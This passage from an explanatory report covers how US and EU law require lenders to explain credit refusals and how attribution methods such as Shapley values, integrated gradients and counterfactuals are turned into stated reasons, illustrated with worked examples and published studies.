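The commentary also requires the reasons to relate to and accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the lender refused the application because of a scoring system, the reasons may come only from factors in that system. The requirement applies even when a reason seems implausible. In the commentary's example, a lender that refused an application because of the age of the applicant's car must say so, although the applicant may not see how that relates to repaying a loan.

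Under the rule, a lender can't give reasons taken from a simpler model that only imitates the lender's scores. It also can't cite a feature that the lender's own model doesn't use, even if observational Shapley values give that feature a nonzero value.

If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that this person reviewed. Many lenders combine a model with human judgement, and the commentary covers the possible sequences:

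| How the lender reached the refusal | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The scoring system refused the application | The factors scored in the system |
| The application passed the scoring system, but a member of staff then refused it | The factors the member of staff reviewed, even if the system had scored some of them too |
| The score fell in a band between approval and refusal, and a member of staff then refused the application | Both the scored factors and the reviewed factors |

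The advice about four reasons applies to the combined total. An attribution can supply reasons for the first kind of refusal and some of the reasons for the last. It can't supply any for the refusal in the middle row, however accurately it describes the model, because the model's output was an approval.

### The methods the commentary accepts

The commentary describes two ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average score on that factor, and both select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. They differ in whose average they use:

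| Method | Applicants whose scores make up the average |
|---|---|
| Comparison with narrow passes | Those whose total score was at the minimum passing score or slightly above it |
| Comparison with everyone | All applicants |

The lender averages the points that applicants received for each factor, not their incomes or card balances. It can calculate these averages while developing the system or while using it.

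According to the commentary, the regulation doesn't require any one method. The commentary accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison, but it doesn't explain how to measure similarity. It could mean that the method selects the same factors, or that it also puts them in the same order. It's also unclear whether the results have to be similar for every applicant or only for most.

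A lender can lawfully compare a rejected applicant with all applicants or with those who narrowly passed, and the choice can affect the reasons it gives. Suppose most applicants ask for large loans but those who narrowly pass ask for small ones. An applicant with a typical request would look normal beside all applicants but weak beside the narrow passes, so loan size might be listed as a reason only under the second comparison. That comparison also depends on the pass mark, because raising it changes who narrowly passes.

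Both methods measure contributions relative to a reference group. Neither uses slopes, and neither compares the applicant with a row of zeros, as input-times-gradient does on raw data. A factor can be selected even if changing it would not have reversed the refusal. The wording assumes that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard. A neural network gives only a total, so a lender must derive separate scores before applying either method.

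The Act shields a lender from liability for anything it does in good faith that follows the CFPB's official commentary. A lender that uses a method other than the two comparisons named there must therefore show that its own method complies.

### Key factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Many lenders buy credit reports and credit scores from outside companies. If a lender turns down an applicant based wholly or partly on information in a consumer report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), also requires it to notify the applicant (Federal Reserve Board, *Equal Credit Opportunity*, 2011).

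If the lender used a credit score in the refusal, the FCRA requires it to disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, in order of importance. The limit rises to five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to list its reasons for the refusal in any particular order.

Regulation B requires a lender to give the reasons for its decision, which can differ completely from the key factors behind the applicant's credit score. Suppose a lender uses a purchased score as one input to its own model and refuses an applicant mainly because the requested loan is too large. Late payments and a short credit history may have lowered the score. Those would be its key factors but not the principal reasons for the refusal, and the company that calculated the score may have known nothing about the loan. The CFPB states in the commentary that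 disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons. One letter can contain both lists, and some of the regulation's sample forms combine the two notices.

An attribution for the lender's own model can't identify the key factors behind a purchased score, because it treats the score as a single feature. At most, it can show that the score counted against the applicant. To find out why the score was low, the lender needs information from the company that supplied it.

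### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

None of these texts makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. The CFPB addressed this point directly in Circular 2022-03, which the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* summarises: companies that use complex algorithms to make lending decisions must still give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal. The article also advises lenders that buy AI models to write contracts that let them vet the models for compliance.

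In the circular, the CFPB rejected the defence that a lender didn't understand its own model well enough to explain it. It also warned in a footnote that methods that analyse a model after training, including gradient-based attributions, only approximate the model. A lender that used them had to be able to validate their accuracy, which might not be possible for less interpretable models.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains ten sample forms for Regulation B, including notices of refusal with a checklist of common reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the list when the real reason was different or more specific. For example, if a model refused an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

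The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Circulars could not create new duties, and withdrawing them did not change the Act, the regulation or the commentary. Most of what the two circulars covered still follows from those texts. The Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons whatever kind of system the lender uses, and the commentary requires the lender to describe the factors accurately. Under Appendix C, a lender can't comply by ticking the closest item on a form if that item isn't the factor it used.

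The footnote on explanation methods is a greater loss. It was a federal statement that lenders had to check methods that approximate a model before relying on them. The remaining federal texts require accurate reasons, so a lender could still be liable if its reasons were wrong, but they don't mention these methods or require a lender to validate them.

In November 2025, the CFPB also proposed changes to Regulation B's rules on discrimination that results from a policy's effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It did not propose changing the rules on notices. Opponents challenged the resulting 2026 amendments in court in October 2026, but that dispute is about discrimination, not how lenders state their reasons.

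### Guidance for bank examiners

National banks also answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), whose examiners check how they manage risk. On 4 November 2026, the agency published a framework for examining banks' use of AI, in a bulletin titled OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the current administration's official name for all AI, including ordinary models. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses it covers (OCC, 2026).

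Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it rates the risk of a particular use, along with the consequences of the decision and whether the bank can reverse it. The framework says that AI's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, but that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations. A bank whose model is difficult to explain must therefore still send the notices that Regulation B requires.

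Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC describes the framework as a resource for examiners that sets no expectations for banks. Banks don't have to use it to assess themselves, and it contains no enforceable standards. It therefore doesn't specify which explanation method a bank must use or how accurate the explanation must be.

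The framework may also have little bearing on the models that make most automated credit decisions. In a footnote, the OCC says the framework applies more to generative AI and AI agents. For other models, it refers examiners to Bulletin 2026-13, which contains general principles for managing model risk. A neural network that scores loan applications would normally fall under that bulletin, which the OCC issued with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In the same bulletin, the OCC (2026) rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

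Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the new framework in a statement that Targeted News Service dates to 23 November 2026. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objected that the framework doesn't address the risk that AI models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, its director of AI, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain why a model had refused someone. A week earlier, the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

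Applicants already have a legal right to specific reasons, whether or not a lender uses AI, so guaranteeing them would partly repeat existing law. A guarantee could still add a requirement that lenders send the reasons without waiting for a request. The proposal for audits goes further. An applicant whose letter lists "card utilisation" and "recent inquiries" can't test whether these were the factors that mattered, but an auditor with access to the model could change them and run it again.

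Phillip Basil, another director at Better Markets, argued that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary gives some support to the charge of inconsistency. Under the framework's instructions to examiners, banks needn't define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet its governance section suggests that the board and senior management may establish one. The summary also shows that the framework discusses the role of boards, although the word "may" leaves the decision to the bank.

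### Colorado

State law can require more than the federal notice. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, including loan decisions. As originally passed, it required a company that made an adverse decision to disclose its principal reasons, how and to what degree the AI system had contributed, what types of data the system had processed, and where the data came from. The person could correct inaccurate personal data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible.

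The legislature amended the law before these duties took effect, and the amended version applies from 1 January 2027. Unlike Regulation B, Colorado's original wording would have required a lender to explain whether the model made the decision or only advised a loan officer. A federal notice can name card utilisation without mentioning that a model was involved. An attribution can't show what role the model played in the lender's decision, since it describes only what happened inside the model.

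### The European Union

European law deals with refusals mainly through rights over personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. She asked the agency how it had reached this result.

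The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. This suggests that a lender using the credit model couldn't meet its duty just by printing the equation, even though the equation is a complete and perfectly faithful account.

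The court also indicated that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, such as telling the refused applicant that a utilisation of 0.4 would have led to approval. US law doesn't require this information. A lender with a flexible model would have to run the model on altered data to get it, since integrated gradients and SHAP don't reliably provide it.

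The court did not accept trade secrecy, which companies often cite, as a general ground for refusing to explain a decision. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The right to an explanation covers only decisions that a company makes without meaningful human involvement. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so the agency can't then avoid its duties by pointing out that the lender made the final choice.

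Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, consumers can request human intervention if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender turns down the application after checking a credit database, it must tell the consumer the result of the check, which database it used and the categories of data it considered.

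Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a more general right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so in consumer lending the Consumer Credit Directive may often take its place. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the date of application, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest.

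### What each law asks for

The laws ask for different things under the name of an explanation:

| Law | Reasons for the result | Data used | How the system was used | What the person can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The principal factors behind the refusal | Only as far as the factors reveal it | Not required | Ask for reasons if the notice didn't include them |
| FCRA | The key factors that lowered a credit score the lender used | The agency that supplied the report | Not required | Get a free copy of the report and dispute errors |
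| Colorado's law as passed in 2024 | The principal reasons | Types and sources of data | How, and how far, the AI system contributed | Correct the data and appeal |
| GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | How the person's data led to the result | A copy of the personal data | The procedure and principles actually applied | Contest the decision and obtain human intervention |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation of the assessment | Categories of data from a credit database | The logic and risks of the automated processing | Obtain a human review |
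| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | Not specified | The role of the AI system | No separate remedy in the article |

The American notice is the easiest of these to produce from a list of scores, because it only has to name the most important negative factors. It is also the hardest for the applicant to check, because a factor such as "card utilisation" comes with no prediction about what would have led to approval. A European applicant who is told that a lower card balance would have led to approval can test that claim by paying down the card and applying again, and would have reason to doubt it if the same model refused them.

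## How are attributions turned into stated reasons?

To write a refusal letter, a lender has to turn an attribution, which is a list of signed numbers, into a few short phrases. The lender chooses an output to explain and a baseline, computes the attributions, keeps the features that lowered the score, groups related ones, ranks the groups and puts the top few into words. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide from a nonprofit research centre, describes lenders making most of these choices while developing the model, then generating test notices for sample applicants and reviewing them with compliance staff or lawyers. A mistake at any step can put a wrong or vague reason in the letter, even if the attributions are exact.

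### Reasons from a scorecard

Lenders were already selecting reasons when they used only scorecards. A conventional scorecard sorts each factor into categories and gives each category a fixed contribution to the score. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe how this contribution starts from the category's weight of evidence:

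weight of evidence = ln(share of defaulters in the category / share of other borrowers in the category)

If 30% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers have utilisation above 0.8, that category's weight of evidence is ln 3, or about 1.1. A regression then multiplies this value by a coefficient for utilisation. Utilisation therefore contributes the same amount to the score of everyone in the category, whether they have fifteen years of punctual payments or two years with recent arrears.

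Because each factor has its own points, the lender can find reasons just by subtracting the applicant's points on each factor from the maximum possible and listing the factors with the largest losses. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, call this method, "points below maximum", an industry standard.

In the credit model, suppose the best possible values are an income of $150,000, a request for $5,000, no card debt and no inquiries. The refused applicant loses 2.7 points for utilisation, 2.25 for the amount, 2.0 for inquiries and 1.8 for income. This ranking depends on where the lender sets the maximum. If the best income were $250,000, the applicant would lose 3.8 points for income, and it would become the top reason.

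### Choosing the output

In a 2022 paper from the bank Wells Fargo, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues recommend explaining the log-odds of default instead of the probability. The log-odds are the model's score before it is converted to a probability, and models are usually simpler on that scale.

Their models predict default, so a positive attribution counts against the applicant. In the credit model, a high score is good, so a positive attribution counts in the applicant's favour. A lender that confused the two conventions would list an applicant's strengths as the reasons for refusal.

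The score may also be the wrong output to explain. Suppose a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years but still runs the model on every application. For an applicant refused under this rule, an attribution of the model's score could give high weight to utilisation and inquiries, although neither affected the refusal.

### Choosing the comparison group

Regulation B's official commentary accepts comparisons with narrow passes and with all applicants. Suppose the applicants at the pass mark have an average income of $55,000, request $24,000, use half their card credit and have two recent inquiries. In the credit model, a person with these values scores exactly 0. The table compares this baseline with three others:

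| Baseline | Income | Amount | Utilisation | Inquiries | Reasons, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow passes | +0.1 | +0.6 | −1.2 | −1.0 | Utilisation, inquiries |
| All applicants | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.5 | Utilisation, inquiries |
| Best possible values | −1.8 | −2.25 | −2.7 | −2.0 | Utilisation, amount, inquiries, income |
| Zero (raw input-times-gradient) | +1.2 | −3.0 | −2.7 | −2.0 | Amount, utilisation, inquiries |

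The contributions in the top row add up to −1.5, the whole gap between the refused applicant's score and the pass mark. Both comparisons from the commentary produce the same two reasons in the same order. Compared with the applicants who narrowly passed, the refused applicant earns slightly more and asked for a smaller loan, so income and loan amount can't explain why they passed and this applicant didn't.

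Raw input-times-gradient would rank the loan amount first. The letter would then list the size of the loan as the main problem, even though the person had asked for $4,000 less than applicants who narrowly passed. If the letter had room for only two reasons, it would also leave out the inquiries.

For this applicant, neither comparison selects the top factor from raw input-times-gradient. The method therefore fails the commentary's "substantially similar" test, whether or not the order of the factors counts. This is a reading of the commentary's wording, not a court's finding, and one applicant can't show how often the results would differ.

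If the lender moved each input's zero point to its average among applicants who narrowly passed, input-times-gradient would give exactly the scores in the top row. Integrated gradients gives the same scores when it uses those averages as its baseline.

Points below maximum isn't clearly safe either. In this example it ranks the amount second and also lists income, although the applicant did better on both than those who narrowly passed. McBurnett and colleagues still prefer the maximum as a reference for Shapley values. They argue that comparing someone who scores 600 with an average of 675 gives a mix of positive and negative contributions, which makes it hard to say why the lender refused. With a maximum of 850 as the reference, every contribution in a suitably constrained model is a loss.

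But the lender can leave the positive contributions out of the letter. The commentary explicitly accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants. A comparison with the maximum explains why an applicant's score isn't perfect, but nearly everyone the lender approves also has an imperfect score.

Nair and colleagues discuss several other references, including the median of each feature and the closest point at which the model would approve the applicant. Their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each feature, a profile with a 1.6% predicted probability of default. The hypothetical lender refuses anyone above 25%, and one refused applicant has a probability of 29.4%. On the log-odds scale, this applicant is 3.24 units from the reference but only 0.22 from approval. Most of the gap that the attributions explain is therefore between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

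Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference closer to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. The commentary's comparison with applicants who narrowly passed also supports this choice.

Many different profiles have the same score, however, so requiring the reference to be close to the pass mark does not determine which one to use. Someone identical to the refused applicant, except that they asked for $10,000, would also score 0. With that person as the reference, the amount would get the full −1.5 and be the only reason.

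The choice of comparison group matters even when it contains only applicants who narrowly passed. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records, trained a tree ensemble to predict default and set it to refuse the riskiest 20%. They then explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing each refused applicant with 50 who narrowly passed. In one version they chose the 50 at random. In another they chose those the trees had treated most like the refused applicant. Switching between the two versions changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulation changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

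In the most pronounced case they found, an applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their card limit:

| | Random narrow passes | Similar narrow passes |
|---|---|---|
| Share with any late payments | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | −0.07 | 1.14 |

Positive contributions mark features that raised the predicted risk. The applicant stood out for late payments when compared with a random group, and for heavy card use when compared with people who had also paid late. Both sets of contributions add up correctly, so a completeness check can't be used to choose between the groups.

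This also makes "substantially similar" hard to apply strictly. If the standard required the same leading reason for almost every applicant, two reasonable ways of sampling applicants who narrowly passed would not count as similar. CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, an archived post about AI in lending, says that the commentary's example methods date from 1982 and that how they apply to current AI models may be uncertain. A warning at the top of the page now says that the post's account of the notice rules is incomplete and that lenders should not use technology for which they can't give accurate reasons.

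### Dividing the gap between features

According to FinRegLab, some companies at first explained complex models by building a simpler "proxy" model to imitate them and reading its weights. McBurnett and colleagues tested this with a neural network and a logistic regression that used the same 30 features. For people the network scored at 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The two models' lists of reasons differed in content or order for 95% of the people they checked. One person's main reason changed from debts in collection to card utilisation, which wasn't among the network's top four. FinRegLab concludes that lenders shouldn't use proxy models for notices.

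Nair and colleagues instead divide the gap in the actual model's output between the refused applicant, D, and an approved reference, A. If two features interact, the contribution of each is an average over the two possible values of the other:

contribution of feature 1 = ½ × [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½ × [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

Suppose the credit model also subtracted half the product of utilisation and inquiries. The product is 3.6 for the refused applicant and 1 for the average narrow pass, so the new term widens the gap between their scores by 1.3 points. Through this term, raising utilisation from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.8 points when there are four inquiries and by 0.4 when there are two, so utilisation's attribution is the average, −0.6. The same calculation gives −0.7 for inquiries. Integrated gradients divides this term in the same way, because the average of each feature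 along the straight line is halfway between its two values.

For more features, the method becomes Baseline Shapley, which calculates Shapley values against this one reference. It needs 2ᴷ runs of the model for K features. Nair and colleagues consider this practical for up to about 20 features, or about a million runs.

Unlike gradient-based methods, it also works for tree ensembles. FinRegLab reports that lenders have increasingly moved to Shapley values for complex models. Nair and colleagues still object to explaining models with steps. Two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a step, so that one is approved and the other refused, and the difference between their predicted risks stays the same however close they are. Nair and colleagues argue that a lender couldn't justify this to the refused applicant. This objection is stronger against the model than against the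 stated reason, because "Utilisation above 0.6" could accurately describe why the model treated the two differently even if the rule makes little sense.

### Keeping, grouping and ranking

A lender that ranks features by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign, may list features that helped the applicant among its reasons for refusal. Compared with the narrow passes, the refused applicant's third-largest contribution is the +0.6 for the amount, which counted in the applicant's favor. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to write an explanation from the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values. The prompt gives the direction of each effect, so the model could correctly describe the amount as a strength. A lender that copied the same three features into a list of reasons for refusal would give a false reason.

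Grouping features is necessary because credit models often contain several measures of the same thing. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated records of 50,000 card customers, with ten features. One refused applicant had an 86% predicted probability of default. When each feature was treated separately, the largest contributions were 1.85 for accounts 30 days late, 1.71 for the amount overdue, 1.57 for the age of the oldest credit account and 0.98 for another count of late accounts. Three of the four reasons on a list would therefore have been about late payments. Treating those three features as one factor gave 4.48 for late payments and 1.79 for the age of credit.

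The grouped contribution differs from the sum of the separate ones, which is 4.55 here. The difference was larger for the applicant's two measures of debt, which contributed −0.17 when added up separately but −0.33 when calculated together. The group calculation switches all of a group's features at once, so it never combines the applicant's value for one with the reference's value for another. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that lenders therefore can't in general get correct group scores by adding up standard tree-based SHAP output. Yet FinRegLab describes adding up individual factors as part of lenders' grouping process. The sums still account for the whole gap, but the groups may rank differently.

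Broad groups also hide information. A group called "credit history" could combine a large negative contribution from late payments with a positive one from old accounts, and the two could cancel. If a group combines balance, limit and utilisation, its contribution doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

Ranking features is also a problem when they interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5.

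| | Shapley contribution | Improvement from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A letter giving two reasons chosen by Shapley value would name late payments and inquiries. If the recorded utilisation was wrong, the applicant would have no prompt to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either reason given.

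Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't always better. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that lenders who rank by Shapley value need to explain why the way a joint effect is divided should decide which reasons an applicant sees. A lender could run both calculations and check the cases where the results differ, although the commentary doesn't require this.

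### Putting the reasons into words

The last step replaces column names with everyday language. According to FinRegLab, lenders disagree about how much detail helps. The reason "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" would alert someone who had never missed a mortgage payment to a mistake in their credit file. But it might lead someone else to prioritize their mortgage over other debts, even though serious arrears on those debts would hurt their score just as much. Some lenders therefore prefer the broader "recent delinquencies on credit accounts".

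Some lenders also state the direction of the problem, with separate reasons for too many credit lines and too few, although the commentary doesn't require it. This is more useful to applicants but also introduces the risk of sending someone the wrong reason.

The simulated applicant with the serious delinquency shows how an accurate reason can still mislead. Compared with randomly chosen applicants who narrowly passed, the age of the credit file raised this person's predicted risk by 0.40, the second-largest adverse contribution. The oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had built their simulation so that a young file reduced the risk for people with high utilisation, and this applicant did not get that reduction. "Length of credit history" would be an accurate reason, but almost any reader would take it to mean that the history was too short. Adding "too long"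 would correct the direction but still not mention that the effect depended on utilisation. The CFPB's archived post lists how to word such relationships among its open questions.

### Constraining the direction of each effect

Many lenders avoid some of these problems by training models with monotonicity constraints, such as requiring that more late payments never reduce the predicted risk. If an applicant is worse than the reference on a constrained feature, neither Baseline Shapley nor integrated gradients can give that feature a favourable contribution, so the lender can safely write, for example, "too many late payments".

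Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should always follow well-established relationships of this kind. They constrained six of their ten features, and the network predicted slightly better on new cases than an unconstrained one. The constrained network had a 0.797 probability of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, compared with 0.787 for the unconstrained one. The data were simulated, so constraints could still make predictions worse on a real portfolio.

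Using real credit records, McBurnett and colleagues found serious faults in an unconstrained neural network. It gave people higher scores when they had larger overdue debts. Its lists of reasons almost always differed from those of a constrained network trained on the same features, and they called some of the results "nonsensical". On another dataset, a constrained network with 30 features performed almost as well as an unconstrained tree ensemble with 80 (0.421 versus 0.424 on a common measure of ranking accuracy).

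All six researchers worked for the credit bureau Equifax, which owns the constrained model. Their comparison also doesn't show that the explanations were unfaithful. If a network really counts overdue debt in an applicant's favor, an attribution that shows this is accurate, and the lender has learned that it shouldn't use the network. The researchers partly accept this, concluding that the problem is how lenders build a model, not how they explain it.

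Constraints can't help with features that have no single right direction, such as the number of credit accounts. They also don't determine the baseline, the grouping or the ranking.

### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation computed afterwards can't match a complex model on every input, because if it did, it could replace the model. For data with meaningful features, such as credit records, Rudin contends that interpretable models are often just as accurate, so lenders have little reason to accept the risk of a wrong explanation.

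This is a strong argument for lenders, who have to give reasons for every refusal. Anyone can check the arithmetic of a short scorecard, and the lender doesn't need to estimate what the model did. Equifax's two models also performed almost equally well, which suggests that a simpler model may lose little accuracy.

FinRegLab takes a less absolute view. Most lenders combine constraints on the model with explanation methods applied afterwards, and complex models can find patterns that simpler ones miss. Even a simple model's weights, though easy to read, don't explain why the developer chose its inputs. For example, a developer who has four similar measures of a person's card limits may keep two for a regression without knowing what each one captures or why the others were less useful.

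The credit model also shows a limit to Rudin's argument. The model has four features and one line of arithmetic, yet the baselines in the table produce three different lists of reasons for the same refusal. A readable model removes errors in calculating the contributions, but people still have to choose which baseline to use when deciding which reasons are "principal".

### Telling applicants what would have changed the decision

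Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed another alternative in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The lender would tell the applicant about a small change that would have led to approval. The applicant could then act on this information and test the claim, and the lender wouldn't have to reveal the model or divide its score among the inputs.

Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, describe Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual as the closest case that the model classifies differently. They measure closeness by adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's typical spread:

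distance = Σⱼ |new valueⱼ − old valueⱼ| / MADⱼ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose it is $15,000 for income, $5,000 for the amount, 0.2 for utilisation and 1 for inquiries. For the refused applicant, the single changes that lead to approval have these distances:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Request $10,000 instead of $20,000 | 2 |
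| Reduce utilisation from 0.9 to 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Have 1 inquiry instead of 4 | 3 |
| Earn $135,000 instead of $60,000 | 5 |

The notice would tell the applicant to ask for $10,000. But if the typical spread of loan requests were $3,000, that change would have a distance of 3.3, and the notice would recommend paying down the cards instead. The advice would change because of the spread in other people's requests, even though the model and the applicant stayed the same.

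GradCFA lets the user restrict this search by fixing some features, limiting others to a range and allowing some to move in only one direction. It follows gradients to find several different counterfactuals and scores each feature by averaging its gradients during the search. These scores have no signs, so a lender couldn't tell from them alone which features counted against someone.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and principal reasons*, argue that both kinds of notice have a common weakness. Each highlights a few features and leaves out the rest, so whoever writes the notice has a great deal of power over what the applicant learns. They identify several assumptions behind such notices:

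- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. Someone could lower their utilisation by repaying debt or by getting a higher limit.
- The data show how difficult different changes are. The usual spread of card balances doesn't reveal whether this applicant has any savings.
- The features matter only for this decision. Spending those savings on card debt could leave the applicant unable to pay the rent.
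- The model is stable, monotonic and has two outcomes. The lender might raise the pass mark before the applicant returns, or approve the loan at a much higher interest rate.

These objections apply more directly to counterfactual notices, because a sentence about what would have led to approval sounds like advice. A list of principal reasons does not imply that changing them would lead to approval, but applicants may still treat it as advice and change the things listed.

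A counterfactual alone would not clearly meet the US rules either. The refused applicant's counterfactual names the amount requested, but neither of the commentary's comparisons would select that factor, because the applicant did better on it than those who narrowly passed and as well as the average applicant. A lender could give utilisation and inquiries as the reasons and add that it would have approved a request for $10,000. It could also hold that offer open for a stated period, which would make it a counteroffer and protect the applicant if the model later changed.

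## How do attribution-based reasons fare on credit data?

Invented applicants can show how a stated reason goes wrong, but not how often this happens on real credit records. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (Modarres, Louie and colleagues, 2018), by researchers at Columbia University and the bank Capital One, was an early test. They trained a small neural network to predict whether borrowers would fall 90 days behind on their payments, using a dataset of applications for home-equity credit lines that the scoring company FICO had released for a public competition. They then explained the network's predictions with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME.

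The explanations were judged against a logistic regression trained on the same data, with its weights treated as the correct answer. Integrated gradients put all of the regression's seven most important features at the top, DeepLIFT six and LIME only two. The methods ordered the features differently. By average distance, however, LIME's scores were closest to the regression's weights.

### Another model's weights as the answer key

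The regression and the network were both 73% accurate, but equally accurate models can rely on different features, especially when the features are correlated. A faithful attribution of the network could therefore fail the test. The test can also penalise a method for correctly giving two people different reasons, as can OpenXAI's comparison with model weights.

Modarres and colleagues chose the weights because practitioners and regulators already accept them. They also found that the features with the largest weights carried the most information about who would repay. The weights are therefore a good description of the data, but integrated gradients was supposed to explain the network. Modarres and colleagues leave open whether the remaining differences came from what the network had learned or from errors in the attributions. The seven matches therefore show that integrated gradients roughly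 agreed with what a credit analyst would expect, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Their second experiment, which didn't require knowing the correct explanations, measured how much each applicant's scores changed across many baselines. When they drew baselines at random from the range of the data, the choice of baseline could affect an explanation as much as the applicant's profile did. The scores varied less when they used only baselines to which the network gave a 50% probability of default, and still less when they used the ten of those baselines most similar to the applicant.

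They also checked two baselines that a lender might find more natural: the average applicant and someone with no credit history. The network gave the average applicant a 59% probability of being a bad risk. With a 50% cut-off, it would refuse that applicant too, which makes the average a poor baseline for explaining a refusal. The person with no history is a worse one, because the network gave them a probability of almost 100%. Almost any refused applicant has a lower predicted risk than that, so the contributions would add up in the refused applicant's favour. Yet input-times-gradient on raw data makes close to this comparison, since the person with no history has zero accounts, zero years of history and zero inquiries. The all-zero baseline also fails in the four-feature credit model, but in the opposite direction, because that model easily approves the all-zero applicant.

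### Three thousand refusals

A much larger study tested explanations without assuming that anyone knew the right answer. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, worked with P-R Stark and others at FinRegLab to evaluate commercial explanation software alongside free tools. They used credit bureau records for more than 600,000 Americans who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012, and trained four models to predict default:

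| Model | Features | Probability of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Tree ensemble | 652 | 0.871 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

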